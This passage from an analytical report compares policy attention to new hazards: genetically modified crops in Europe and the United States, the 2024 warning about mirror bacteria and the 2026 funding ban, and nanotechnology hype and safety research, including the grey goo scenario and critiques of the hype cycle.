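Some new fields never form a stable policy community of their own. The subject may fade, or an existing community may absorb it, as when a transport ministry deals with self-driving cars or a medical regulator deals with diagnostic software. Absorption can be sensible, because the older body already has inspectors and legal powers. It also makes the new hazard part of an established routine. According to punctuated equilibrium theory, the hazard should then get small, steady adjustments and little public notice until something upsets the arrangement.

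## Genetically modified crops from 1996 and mirror bacteria from 2024

Farmers first planted genetically modified (GM) crops on a large scale in 1996. These are plants to which scientists have added genes from another organism, usually so that they make their own insecticide or survive a weedkiller. American regulators handled GM crops through their existing routines, and the crops spread with little public notice. European governments stopped approving new ones for more than five years and wrote new laws for them. The seeds were equally new in both places, so most of the difference in response must have come from something other than novelty.

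Mirror bacteria, which a group of scientists warned about in December 2024, are a useful contrast to genetically modified crops because they lack the usual promoters of a new technology. Nobody has made one, and hardly anyone would profit from doing so.

### Europe after mad cow disease

European shoppers did not reject GM food at first. In February 1996 two British supermarket chains began selling purée made from GM tomatoes. It was clearly labelled as GM, cost less than ordinary purée, and sold well.

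The next month the British government announced that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from cattle with bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease. The disease eventually killed 178 people in Britain. Ministers had insisted for years that British beef was safe. That autumn the first American GM soybeans reached Europe, mixed with ordinary ones and unlabelled, so shoppers could not avoid them as they could the purée.

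BSE, which was unrelated to genetic modification, had taught people that officials could be wrong about food that looked normal and that the harm might take years to appear. In *Science, Society and Public Confidence in Food Risk Management*, the psychologist Lynn Frewer lists GM foods, BSE and a dangerous strain of *E. coli* among the subjects that made people cynical about how officials manage food risks.

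The dates and places of European opposition to GM crops fit poorly with the common account that mad cow disease (BSE) was its main cause. The European Community had required official consent for every release of a GM organism since 1990, six years before the announcement about beef. Austria had found no cases of BSE when it banned an insect-resistant maize in early 1997, soon after the European Union (EU) approved it. Britain had found more than 170,000 cases, yet its government was among the more supportive of the new crops. Direct experience of the disease therefore cannot explain which governments objected, but it may explain why British shoppers and supermarkets turned against GM food when their government did not.

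The Pusztai affair began in August 1998, when Arpad Pusztai, a biochemist at the Rowett Institute in Aberdeen, said on television that rats fed experimental GM potatoes had grown less and had weaker immune systems. The potatoes were not on sale. His institute suspended him within days. In February 1999 some twenty scientists publicly took his side, and British newspapers ran GM stories for weeks. The Royal Society reviewed the work that June and judged the experiments too flawed to support his conclusion. By then the large supermarket chains were taking GM ingredients out of their own-brand food. Parliament's science office commissioned a report on the press debate from Durant and Lindsey (2000), who used data on newspaper coverage.

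The EU had already stopped approving GM products in October 1998, four months before the newspapers took up the story, so the coverage did not start the halt, though it probably made it harder to end. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg said they would block new approvals until there were rules for labelling GM products and tracing them through the food supply. The United States challenged the halt at the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2003. The EU approved a few products in spring 2004, but thirty were still waiting (Nisbet and Huge, 2006, *Attention Cycles and Frames in the Plant Biotechnology Debate*).

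The rules that replaced the halt have lasted much longer than the alarm. Under laws passed in 2003, European sellers must label any food in which GM material makes up more than 0.9% of an ingredient, and companies must keep records that trace it from the farm. The European Food Safety Authority, which the EU founded in 2002 after mad cow disease and other food scares, assesses each application. A WTO panel ruled in 2006 that the halt had caused undue delay, but the halt had already ended, and the ruling left the new laws in place. In 2015 the EU let its members ban GM cultivation for reasons other than safety, and seventeen countries and parts of two more did so. In December 2025 negotiators for the Council and the European Parliament agreed to free many gene-edited plants from most of the GM rules. The deal covers newer methods that were less familiar to the public than those still under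 the strict rules.

### What the coverage of 1999 did to British opinion

Researchers seldom have surveys from before a scare, but *The media and genetically modified foods* (Frewer, Miles and Marsh, 2002) tests the theory of social amplification with data on British attitudes to GM food collected before, during and after the media coverage of spring 1999.

People rated the risk higher as the coverage grew and lower again as it faded. They also rated the benefits lower as the coverage grew, and that rating did not recover. Their trust in the bodies responsible for protecting the public did not change.

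Changes in the amount of publicity probably moved opinion in both directions. A novelty effect would also produce the fall in perceived risk, but publicity is the simpler explanation because GM food was only months more familiar after the coverage than before it, while the amount of reporting had changed much more. Frewer and colleagues had no comparison group of people who missed the news, and they measured public opinion, not what officials did.

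The lasting drop in perceived benefits may matter more for policy. A politician who wanted to relax the rules in 2002 would have faced voters who were no longer very frightened but saw nothing to gain. The early GM crops mostly saved farmers money and labour, so other voters had little benefit to weigh against even a small worry.

The finding on trust is consistent with the mad cow disease (BSE) explanation but does not confirm it. If BSE had already lowered confidence in regulators by 1996, a survey that began later would show low, steady trust. Other research on the same months gives some support to the idea that people judged GM food by their past experience. HSE's *Social amplification of risk* (2001), a study for Britain's workplace safety regulator, examined newspaper and television reporting of risk in the first half of 1999. It concluded that people do not passively absorb what experts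 tell them but combine news reports with their own experience and knowledge.

### The quieter American history

The decisions that kept GM crops from drawing much political attention in the United States were made before the crops reached the market. In 1986 the Reagan administration, which feared that Congress might pass a special law on biotechnology, told agencies to judge a product by its characteristics and not by how it was made. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the EPA and the Department of Agriculture divided the work under existing laws. When it reviewed a bioengineered hormone that makes cows give more milk, the FDA held that social and economic effects were not grounds for refusing approval or requiring a label. Its 1992 rules on GM food did not require approval before sale.

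These choices determined who could usefully take part. The agencies could accept a toxicologist's argument about whether a tomato was safe to eat, but not an argument based on a small farmer's fear of becoming dependent on one seed company.

Matthew Nisbet and Mike Huge searched the *New York Times* and *Washington Post* from 1978 through 2004 and found 767 articles on plant biotechnology. They recorded who wrote each article and scored it on nine themes, which they call frames. Some were technical, such as regulation, markets and new research, and others were more dramatic, such as ethics, political conflict and scientific uncertainty. A theme scored 0 if absent, 1 if present and 2 if it led the article. The table gives yearly averages calculated from their totals, and each kind of reporter's share of all articles, including opinion pieces.

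| Period | Articles a year | Science reporters | Business reporters | Political and general reporters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980–87 | 11 | 38% | 14% | 1% |
| 1988–94 | 14 | 23% | 11% | 12% |
| 1995–97 | 11 | 15% | 27% | 0% |
| 1998–99 | 70 | 15% | 25% | 1% |
| 2000–02 | 102 | 9% | 32% | 12% |
| 2003–04 | 53 | 4% | 40% | 2% |

Press coverage of the crops was lowest while they were reaching the market, which was also when commercial hype was greatest. Monsanto, the leading company, ran a worldwide campaign promoting the benefits of plant biotechnology, and its share price rose from $10 to nearly $60. Articles in those years paid less attention to scientific uncertainty than in any other period. The industry's hype attracted investors but little scrutiny from the press or Congress.

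Coverage of GM crops rose in 1999, after a letter in *Nature* reported that monarch butterfly caterpillars had died in a laboratory after eating pollen from GM maize. It peaked the next year with StarLink, a GM maize that the EPA had approved only for animal feed because its insecticidal protein might cause allergies. Larry Bohlen, an environmental campaigner, suspected that StarLink was getting into human food, and a coalition of groups paid for a laboratory test of Taco Bell taco shells, which found it. Bohlen searched a newspaper database for a sympathetic reporter and took the result to the *Washington Post*, which ran the story on 18 September 2000. Kraft recalled the shells four days later.

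Other companies recalled millions of boxes, and Aventis, which had developed StarLink, dismissed three senior executives of its crop division and put the division up for sale. In December the press reported that the EPA had known about the contamination as early as 1997. Newspapers mostly left this story to business and science reporters, though they could have treated it as a cover-up. Federal health officials later tested people who had reported allergic reactions and found no evidence that StarLink was to blame. Regulation changed only slightly, and Representative Dennis Kucinich's bills to require labels and more testing failed year after year.

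Even at its peak, plant biotechnology was a minor news subject. By a keyword count, the two newspapers ran 155 articles on it in 2000, compared with 463 on faulty Firestone tyres, 324 on the Human Genome Project and more than 1,000 on the presidential election. The election and the disputed Florida count took up much of the news space in the weeks when the StarLink story might have grown.

In the same count, 158 articles were about food poisoning, which the federal government then estimated killed about 5,000 Americans a year. Nobody is known to have died from eating a GM crop, and the US National Academies concluded in 2016 that GM foods on the market were no more dangerous to eat than others. Judging by harm so far, the American press gave GM crops too much attention, even though they caused little fuss in the United States. Newspaper coverage is not the same as policy attention, though,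 and American agencies spent far more on ordinary food safety than on GM food.

Nisbet and Huge give two reasons for the low level of conflict. First, specialised agencies handled the issue, advised mainly by scientists and industry, and Congress and the White House mostly stayed out. Second, science and business reporters wrote most of the stories, and they wrote about regulations and markets. Political reporters are more numerous, have more space, and prefer to cover contests. Nisbet and Huge contrast GM crops with stem cell research, another new biotechnology, which drew nearly 500 articles in the two newspapers in 2001. Political and general reporters wrote 25% of that coverage, compared with 12% for GM crops at their peak, and 34% appeared on the opinion pages, compared with 21%.

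Nisbet and Huge's explanation based on where officials handled GM crops is stronger than their explanation based on which reporters covered them. Political reporters who wrote about GM crops gave political conflict an average score of 0.51, hardly more than the 0.46 of business reporters. If political reporters had written all the business stories in the same way, the average for all news articles would have risen only from 0.48 to 0.50. When political reporters wrote about stem cells, their average was 1.6, because the president had to decide whether to fund the research and religious groups opposed it. GM crops mostly lacked that kind of political fight. The choice of reporter therefore looks more like a result of where officials were handling the issue than a separate cause. Nisbet and Huge accept that coverage both reflects and shapes policy, and they tested their model on only one issue.

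Pressure to label GM food eventually came from the states. Vermont passed a law requiring labels in 2014. In 2016, twenty years after the crops had become common, Congress replaced it with a weaker national requirement to disclose GM ingredients.

### A warning about organisms that do not exist

Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed units. A mirror bacterium would have all these molecules reversed. Existing life cannot evolve into one, because the molecules would all have to reverse at once, but a laboratory might eventually build one.

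In December 2024, 38 researchers argued in *Science* that nobody should make mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary bacteria. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) describes a danger that starts with the immune system, which recognises invaders largely by the shape of their molecules. Many of its mechanisms work badly on reversed molecules. Bacteria regularly get into the body through small breaks in the skin, gut and lungs, and a healthy immune system clears them. It might fail to clear mirror bacteria, which could then multiply until they killed the host. The viruses that normally infect bacteria could not infect them, and many of the organisms that eat bacteria might be unable to digest them. Mirror bacteria could find food, because some nutrients common in nature are identical to their mirror images. The result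 might be an invasive species that caused fatal infections in many plants and animals, including people.

Adamala and colleagues call their analysis uncertain. Nobody has been able to test a mirror bacterium, so their evidence comes from experiments on separate mirror molecules and from knowledge of ordinary bacteria. They estimated that the ability to make one was at least a decade away, and thought that most of the expected benefits, such as long-lasting drugs made of mirror molecules, could be achieved without living mirror cells. They recommended that funders not support any attempt to create mirror bacteria and that governments consider controls on a few key components, such as a complete mirror genome, but they thought research on mirror drugs should continue.

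The biologists at Asilomar allowed most work to resume under containment, but the scientists who warned about mirror bacteria in 2024 argued that containment would not be enough, because laboratories have accidents and anyone with a crippled mirror bacterium could remove its safeguards fairly easily. They also put the burden of proof on those who want to build the organisms, as Congress had done with makers of new drugs and pesticides.

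Some of the 38 had hoped to create mirror bacteria one day, and most had at first doubted that the risk was serious. Their change of mind gives the warning some weight, just as Roy Curtiss's carried weight in the dispute over recombinant DNA. But they gave up less than it might seem, because the goal was distant and they could continue their other research.

### What officials had done by late 2026

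The most concrete government action came from the United States. In 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to stop funding "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which makes germs more harmful or more infectious. The main worry behind the order was that a laboratory accident might have started the COVID-19 pandemic. The resulting policy (United States Government, 2026) is dated 20 July and was released on 28 July, according to NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). It bans federal funding for seven kinds of work. The first is making a biological agent more harmful, which, according to a footnote, "includes creation of mirror organisms." The twelve-page document mentions mirror organisms only in this footnote, which is repeated beside the definitions.

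A researcher or institution that breaks the rules can lose federal funding for life sciences for up to five years. An institution that takes federal money must also report any work of the banned kind it does with private money. But the policy does not forbid private work, and according to the policy, stopping such work would take a new law. Purely computational research is exempt in most cases. The policy names only the organisms, so whether it covers making a complete mirror genome will depend on how agencies and reviewers interpret the rules on work that could lead to a mirror organism.

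The ban on funding for mirror bacteria came nineteen months after the warning in *Science*. NIH's guidelines had come twenty-three months after Paul Berg's 1974 request. The ban was quick mainly because a larger policy was already on its way. COVID-19 had opened a policy window for that policy, which included the ban in a footnote. The loudest objections were to the rest of the policy. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that the American Society for Microbiology feared the broad definitions would weaken the country's response to outbreaks.

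By March 2026 the UN Scientific Advisory Board, which chooses its topics on the advice of the Secretary-General, had also published a brief on mirror life. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) quotes the brief's conclusion that "the ability to develop [mirror life] is growing," partly because laboratories have already made enzymes that copy mirrored genetic material. In 2025 UNESCO's bioethics committee had gone further, recommending a precautionary moratorium on creating mirror cells.

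No government had passed a law against research on mirror bacteria by September 2026, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese article on new American rules for high-risk pathogen research. Scientists disagreed about whether a ban made sense so early. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein and colleagues, 2026), published by the research organisation RAND in November, estimates that the first mirror organism is perhaps ten to thirty years away.

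This is a small amount of policy attention, and a count of laws or new agencies would not include it. Judged by harm so far, any attention is too much. Judged by expected harm, the answer is unclear, because nobody can say how likely a mirror bacterium is or how deadly it would be. The best argument for the attention is that an hour of official work may do an unusual amount of good now. Ireland reports that no group is known to be trying to make a mirror organism, so officials can forbid it without closing a laboratory or an industry. Waiting would bring better evidence, but by then companies and research groups might have something to lose from a ban. The argument is weaker for the further controls on components, because these could slow work on useful drugs.

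Even without promoters, there was some exaggeration. Magazine headlines were more confident than the article in *Science*, and Ireland's headline describes scientists begging each other to stop "before it's too late." At a 2026 panel in Geneva, Gérard Escher, an adviser to a foundation that studies emerging science, recommended a few narrow prohibitions over sweeping global rules. GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026) reports that he wanted to prepare for cases where public narratives run ahead of the science. The sources also overlap. Matthew Nicotra, one of the RAND guide's five authors, signed the warning in *Science*, as did John Glass, the biologist whose words gave Ireland a headline. An official who read all three might think they were more independent than they are, which is how an availability cascade begins.

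### How much two cases can settle

The history of GM crops is good evidence that equal novelty can lead to very unequal attention. The same seeds arrived in the same years, yet one government halted approvals and the other left the matter to existing agencies. American stem cell research is further evidence, since it was also a new biotechnology and became a national political issue within a few years. Novelty may have been necessary in each case, but it did not determine how much attention followed.

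The mirror bacteria case supports the narrower conclusion that a new hazard can get officials' attention without an industry making grand promises or an accident frightening people. It was apparently enough that the hazard had a specific mechanism, credible scientists argued partly against their own ambitions, their proposal required little of others, and a larger policy was already under way. There was some hype, but the American policy and the UN brief are far more restrained than the headlines.

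Comparing only Europe and the United States cannot establish which of these causes mattered, because any of them could explain the gap. Europe differed in its experience of BSE (mad cow disease), it had a law that had singled out GM organisms since 1990, and Green parties were in several of its governments by 1999. Much of the profit from the early crops also went to American companies and farmers. Comparing European countries with one another is more informative. Austria's ban, for example, counts against the simplest version of the argument from BSE.

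The mirror bacteria case also has a selection problem. This report includes it because the warning succeeded, and nobody has a list of equally plausible warnings that officials never read. Ireland writes that scientists first cautioned against making mirror life in 1992, when the idea was far less familiar than in 2024. The EU, the United States and China later funded projects to create it, some as recently as 2019. Because the technology was also much further off in 1992, comparing the two warnings cannot show whether officials ignored the first because of who gave it or because the danger seemed too remote.

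## Nanotechnology and the study of hype, 2000 to 2015

Nanotechnology is the making and handling of materials between about 1 and 100 nanometres across. A nanometre is a billionth of a metre, and a sheet of paper is about 100,000 nanometres thick. At the nanoscale, familiar substances can become stronger, conduct electricity better, react more readily or change colour.

Unlike mirror bacteria, which had almost no promoters when scientists warned about them in 2024, nanotechnology had an American president promoting it in 2000. The most frightening prediction about it reached a wide public within about three months of his announcement. Nanotechnology also attracted scholars who wanted to know how hype works and how it affects public debate.

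### Self-copying machines

In January 2000 President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative, which coordinates research across federal agencies. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative* (2015), annual funding rose from $464 million in 2001 to a peak of $1.9 billion in 2010. In 2014 the consulting firm Lux Research projected that sales of products using nanotechnology would reach $4.4 trillion in 2018, six times its estimate for 2012. Most of the products on sale at the time offered what the Congressional Research Service calls incremental improvements, such as faster processors, lighter car parts and stain-resistant clothes.

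The best-known warning came from Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. In the April 2000 issue of *Wired*, he argued that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology threatened to make humans "an endangered species", and that people should give up some lines of research. According to a U.S. House of Representatives hearing record, many experts dismissed this as science fiction, but the article "did energize a debate".

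Joy worried that nanotechnology might produce tiny machines that copy themselves without limit, a danger the engineer Eric Drexler had described in *Engines of Creation* (1986). In his example, a machine takes 1,000 seconds to build a copy of itself from whatever is around it, and each copy does the same. After ten hours the machines would have doubled 36 times and numbered more than 68 billion. He calculated that, if nothing stopped them, they would weigh a ton within a day and outweigh the Earth within two. This scenario became known as "grey goo". The arithmetic is right, but it assumes a machine that can build copies from almost anything and never runs short of energy, and nobody knew how to make one. In 2004 Drexler and Chris Phoenix wrote that manufacturers would have no need for such machines and could hardly make one by accident.

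Michael Crichton's novel *Prey* (2002) is about a swarm of escaped nanorobots. Prost (2004), writing for the French embassy in London, reports in *Nanosciences et nanotechnologies* that the novel had led Prince Charles to raise the possibility that grey goo could destroy life on Earth. Charles wrote in July 2004 that he had never used the phrase "grey goo" and that such robots belonged in science fiction.

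Congress took the idea of self-replicating nanomachines seriously enough to mention it in law. The House passed the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act by 405 to 19 in 2003, and the Senate passed it by unanimous consent. The Act mainly organises and funds research, but it also ordered the National Research Council, part of the National Academies, to study what responsible development would require. The text on GovInfo, the government's online archive, lists "self-replicating nanoscale machines or devices" first among the study's subjects.

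Some enthusiasts for Drexler's ideas thought the Act did too little. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, relayed a complaint in a post titled *Omission in the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act*. Congress had asked whether molecules could assemble themselves into useful materials, but not whether machines could build things molecule by molecule. Drexler found this second possibility the most promising and the most dangerous.

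Britain's science minister, Lord Sainsbury, asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering in 2003 to study nanotechnology. One member of their working group wrote in Physics World that hardly a week went by without "another scare story" or news of a breakthrough with great economic potential. The group found no sign that anyone could build self-copying robots in the foreseeable future and confined its discussion of them to an annex. The summary of its report, *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies* (2004), stresses an immediate need for research on a less sensational subject, the health and environmental effects of nanoparticles.

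### Loose particles

Most nanotechnology fixes its structures inside something larger, such as a computer chip. The working group worried about particles that are free to float in air or water. Chemical reactions happen at surfaces, and a gram of 50-nanometre grains has a thousand times as much surface as a gram of 50-micrometre grains. Very small particles can also reach the deepest parts of the lung. The group advised factories and laboratories to treat free nanoparticles as hazardous, and asked for a centre to research them. The government declined to fund the centre, and in 2007 its Council for Science and Technology criticised how little ministers had spent on the research.

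The first public scare about a nanotechnology product was a mistake. In late March 2006 about a hundred people in Germany reported breathing trouble after using Magic Nano, an aerosol that sealed glass and ceramic surfaces, and six went to hospital with fluid in their lungs. The maker recalled the spray, and the ETC Group, a Canadian campaign organisation, repeated its call for a moratorium on nanotechnology. In May the German Federal Institute for Risk Assessment announced that the spray contained no nanoparticles, and that the "nano" in its name referred to the thin film it left behind. Bareis, Roßmann and Bordignon, in *Technology hypes*, observe that people use prefixes such as "nano-" to reach a wider audience even when nobody agrees on what they mean. In this case a company used a fashionable word, and nanotechnology was blamed for an unrelated spray.

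Better evidence of danger came in May 2008, when Craig Poland, Ken Donaldson and colleagues, mostly at the University of Edinburgh, published an experiment with carbon nanotubes, hollow threads of carbon. Long, thin asbestos fibres are dangerous because the body's scavenger cells cannot swallow them whole. The researchers injected different nanotubes into the abdomens of mice, whose lining resembles the one around the lungs, where asbestos causes cancer. Long, straight nanotubes caused the same inflammation and scarring as long asbestos fibres, but short or tangled ones did not. The experiment was a good test of whether shape matters, but it did not show that workers would breathe in enough long nanotubes, that these would reach the lining around the lungs, or that cancer would follow. In 2014 the International Agency for Research on Cancer classified one type of long, rigid nanotube as possibly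 carcinogenic to humans and found too little evidence to classify the rest.

In 2009 Chinese doctors reported serious lung damage in seven women who had worked with a spray paint. Two of the women died. The doctors blamed nanoparticles they had found in the women's lungs. Other scientists pointed out that the women had also breathed fumes in a closed room with a broken extractor, and that those fumes alone could have caused the illness.

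*News coverage of controversial emerging technologies* (Anderson, Brossard and Scheufele, 2012) examined media coverage of the Chinese study. English-language newspapers hardly mentioned it, although it seemed certain to attract reporters because it was new and alarming, scientists disagreed about it, and its implications were wide. Online media covered it more, and Anderson and colleagues suggest that they may not follow the same cycle of attention as print, though one event cannot establish this. The newspapers' neglect may be partly due to doubts about the cause, or to the fact that the victims were factory workers in China. But it is evidence against the idea that novelty is enough to get a hazard into the newspapers, even when people have died.

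### Rules and labels

The EU responded to nanoparticles by requiring labels. A cosmetics law adopted in 2009, which took effect in 2013, requires manufacturers to put the word "nano" in brackets after any ingredient in nanoparticle form. Similar rules followed for food and for products that kill pests and germs. The cosmetics law covers only materials made on purpose, not the particles of the same size that diesel engines and welding torches emit in enormous numbers and that people breathe every day. The label therefore shows that an ingredient is small and manufactured, but not whether it is dangerous.

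American legislators introduced a similar labelling bill for cosmetics in three successive Congresses, but it never passed. In 2012 Congress did tell the FDA to expand its research on nanomaterials. As with genetically modified crops, the same novelty led to new legal duties for companies in Europe and more work for existing agencies in the United States.

Silica dust, an older hazard that scars the lungs of miners and builders, is a useful comparison. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), which advises on workplace hazards, recommended a strict limit on it in 1974. OSHA did not make that limit binding until 2016, 42 years later, when it estimated that the rule would save more than 600 lives a year. NIOSH recommended a limit for carbon nanotubes early, in 2013, mainly on the basis of animal experiments, but OSHA has never made it binding. If officials favour new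 hazards, that bias did not lead to a binding limit on nanotubes.

### What the safety research cost

Budgets are a fuller record of how seriously governments took nanoparticles. The table shows how much of the American initiative's money went to research on health and environmental risks. The last two rows use a newer budget category, "responsible development", so they are not strictly comparable with the others.

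| Fiscal year | Total (millions) | Safety (millions) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | about $1,300 | $37.7 | 3% |
| 2010 | $1,912.8 | $90.2 | 4.7% |
| 2015 | $1,488 | $98.9 | 6.6% |
| 2024 | $2,248.3 | $53.9 | 2.4% |
| 2026 (request) | $1,449.1 | $15.5 | 1.1% |

The early figures for safety research are too high. GAO auditors reviewed 119 projects that agencies had counted as safety research in 2006 and found that 22 were about something else, many of them about using nanotechnology to clean up pollution or detect hazards. Without those 22, safety's share for 2006 would be a little over 2%. The auditors had similar doubts about 18% of the projects they reviewed for 2010 in GAO's *Nanotechnology* (2012). They had asked for clearer reporting rules in GAO's *Nanotechnology* (2008), but the White House science office never issued any. Later figures can also mislead. The National Nanotechnology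 Initiative put safety at more than 10% of its 2016 budget, but that included related work in other programmes, and dedicated research received 7%.

Even so, the rise and fall are probably real. Safety funding more than doubled between 2006 and 2010, then fell by nearly half between 2015 and 2024 while the total budget grew by half. The budgets of single agencies, which depend less on how officials define the category, eventually fell too. In the National Nanotechnology Initiative's 2010 figures, the EPA has $17.1 million for safety research and NIOSH has $8.5 million. The National Science and Technology Council's *National Nanotechnology Initiative Supplement to the President’s 2026 Budget* (2026) lists $2.8 million for the EPA and nothing for NIOSH, but these are requested amounts in a year of deep proposed cuts to science, and Congress can overrule them.

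Spending on safety research fell as the materials became familiar, which is close to what a novelty effect would predict, and the hazard did not obviously shrink in the meantime. But research had also answered some of the early questions, as it had with the K-12 bacteria in the 1970s, and medical nanoparticles now go through the same testing as all other drugs. Even at its peak, the share of spending on dedicated safety research was only about 7%, so it is hard to say that novelty ever brought much money to the study of the risks, though it brought a great deal to the pursuit of the promised benefits.

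### Did grey goo get in the way?

People who wanted more work on nanoparticles had reason to resent the attention given to self-copying robots. Congress put these machines at the top of its list for study in 2003, and three years later nanoparticle safety still received only about 3% of the budget. The president's council of science advisers complained in its third assessment that without better evidence "the distinction between plausible and implausible risks remains unclear", and that some industries were avoiding nanotechnology because of speculative fears.

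But grey goo cannot have received much coverage in the North American press. The Wilson Center's *Nanotechnology Doesn't Make News* describes a 2004 survey of leading newspapers in the United States and Canada by Andrew Laing of Cormex Research. On average, they had run slightly more than one substantial item a month on any aspect of nanotechnology, so grey goo could have displaced little coverage of nanoparticles.

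There is more evidence that the alarm helped. Corporate Watch (2004), a British group that campaigns against big companies, thought Lord Sainsbury had commissioned the inquiry to "park" the controversy by having eminent scientists declare nanotechnology safe. The group is a biased source on the minister's motives. Whatever he intended, officials had asked the inquiry partly about robots, and toxicologists used it to discuss particles. The US Congress had also asked partly about robots when it ordered a study from the National Research Council. The Council carried out that study as part of a wider review, published in 2006, which recommended more money for research on how nanomaterials affect health and the environment.

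Toxicologists who worked on asbestos and air pollution were already interested in very small particles, and would probably have pressed their case without Joy or Crichton. The ETC Group also based its call for a moratorium largely on concerns about untested materials. The alarm therefore probably led officials to consider existing concerns sooner. It did much less to secure funding, as the British government's refusal to pay for a research centre shows.

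### Gartner's hype cycle

Many people describe a history like this one with the hype cycle, a diagram that the American technology consultancy Gartner introduced in 1995 to help companies decide when to invest in something new. It plots expectations of a technology against time. A breakthrough or a product launch raises expectations to a "peak of inflated expectations", and they then collapse into a "trough of disillusionment" when early products disappoint. On the "slope of enlightenment", some companies work out what the technology is good for. The curve levels off at a "plateau of productivity" as ordinary customers adopt it. Unlike Downs's cycle, which ends with a problem that is unsolved and mostly forgotten, Gartner's ends with a product in everyday use.

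Shi and Herniman (2023), in *The role of expectation in innovation evolution*, explain why the hype cycle appealed to managers. The older S-curve tracks how many people have adopted an innovation, so it cannot describe the period before anyone has, when most of the hype cycle happens. But they also find that academic research on the model has done little beyond confirming that hype exists, and that the model's users disagree about whether its vertical axis measures expectations or visibility. Researchers measure visibility by counting news stories, patents or internet searches.

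Counting newspaper articles can misdate the peak of inflated expectations about a technology. American newspapers published the most articles on genetically modified crops around 2000, when unapproved maize had turned up in taco shells, so an article count would place the peak during a food scandal.

Shi and Herniman describe one of the more careful studies, in which Floortje Alkemade and Roald Suurs analysed several thousand public statements about biofuels in the Netherlands between 2000 and 2008. They found signs of a hype cycle in all three technologies they examined. Studies like this tend to start with technologies that people already regard as hyped, which makes a rise and fall easy to find, so they are weak evidence of how often new technologies in general follow the curve.

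Counts that start from a wider list of technologies give the hype cycle model less support. The investor Michael Mullany reviewed the emerging-technology charts that Gartner published between 2000 and 2016. More than 50 of the 200 or so technologies appeared in only one year, and he thought only a handful had plausibly completed the cycle. *The Economist* estimated in 2024 that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go from excitement through disappointment to wide use, and that six in ten of those that reach the disappointment stage never recover. Both counts depend on judgments about what qualifies as disappointment, but in both, most technologies do not complete the cycle.

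The curve is also easy to fit to events after they happen. In 2015, with American spending on nanotechnology down by more than a fifth from its peak, an analyst could have placed the field in the trough. In 2024, with spending at $2.2 billion, the same analyst could have placed it on the slope of enlightenment. To fit the 2026 budget request, the analyst would have to add a second trough. Bareis and colleagues report that the Dutch scholar Arie Rip called the model a "folk theory". They object that it makes claims about the future look scientific. A company whose product is failing can point to the curve as a reason to expect recovery, and an official who believes in the curve may keep funding something that will never work.

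### Promises that become obligations

Researchers in the sociology of expectations study how promises about technology affect what people do, whether or not the promises come true. Harro van Lente and Rip began this work in the 1990s. They argued that a promise about a technology describes a future and also gives people roles in the present. If scientists, companies and ministers all accept that nanotechnology will transform industry, scientists are expected to work on it, companies are expected to prepare for it, and a minister who does nothing is seen as failing the country. Bareis and colleagues add that people who hype a technology stress what will be lost by waiting.

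Shi and Herniman cite Kornelia Konrad's argument that shared expectations give many groups a common point of reference, so that a laboratory, an investor and a regulator can plan around the same future without negotiating it. Expectations guide decisions most when a technology is young, because its performance can't yet be measured. Contradictory results or a rival technology can reverse them.

After the United States launched the National Nanotechnology Initiative (NNI) in 2000, other countries set up programmes of their own. The president's science advisers later recommended more American funding because of competition from countries that had responded to "the example set by the NNI". The initiative had created the competition that was then used to justify more funding. This is the same positive feedback that Baumgartner and Jones found in crime policy.

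The initiative also came under pressure to deliver on its promise. Congress had paid mostly for basic research, and for years reviewers praised the initiative. In their fifth assessment, the science advisers told the agencies to turn research into commercial products and warned that the value of a centrally reported initiative would be "substantially decreased" after another two years without change. Bareis and colleagues call this kind of situation a lock-in, in which people have to deliver on bold claims and find it hard to admit awkward facts.

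Safety research fits this pattern in that it could grow as long as it served nanotechnology's promise. The advisers supported it largely because uncertainty about risks could frighten off investors and customers. They rejected proposals for a separate safety agency or a fixed share of the budget as "misguided". In 2012 the National Research Council found that, despite rising budgets, regulators and consumers still lacked the information they needed to make decisions.

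Promises about technology can also be cynical. Bareis and colleagues cite Cynthia Selin's finding that scientists readily reject some visions among themselves but still use them to win money or legitimacy from politicians. Advocates of nanotechnology had a reason to do this, because the idea of building things atom by atom inspired both excitement about the field and fear of grey goo. They kept the excitement while ridiculing the fear. The sociology of expectations is good at explaining such behaviour, but its evidence comes mostly from case studies of technologies that attracted money. Researchers rarely study promises that nobody believed, so the research cannot show how often promising works.

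### Nordmann's charge against the ethicists

Ethicists also joined in, and the philosopher Alfred Nordmann thought many of them were making matters worse. His 2007 article *If and Then* criticised arguments that start with a remote possibility and end by demanding attention now. In one of his examples, it is reasonable to say that if people could ever conquer ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounts to murder, but not to go on to claim that anyone who doubts that immortality is coming soon is complicit in murder. The second claim drops the "if" and treats a hypothetical as a present concern.

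Dropping the "if" can hide how unlikely a scenario is. If a scenario needs four developments, each with an even chance of happening once the previous one has, its overall chance is about 6%. An ethicist who begins the discussion with all four in place is treating the scenario as certain. Grey goo and much of the early writing on nanotechnology and human enhancement had this structure.

Nordmann's second point was that ethical concern is a limited resource and that speculation squanders it. Bareis and colleagues summarise his fear as one of "tunnel visions" that draw attention and ethical effort away from more pressing issues.

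The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied in 2008 that a ban on speculation would leave scientists without ethical guidance until it was too late to use it, and would rule out some of the most important questions in ethics. She thought people should decide what they value most and work out how to protect it from present and future threats. This is a good answer to anyone who wants to exclude remote possibilities altogether. It is a weaker answer to the complaint about the missing "if", because even someone who accepts Roache's view has to know how likely a scenario is before deciding how much time to give it.

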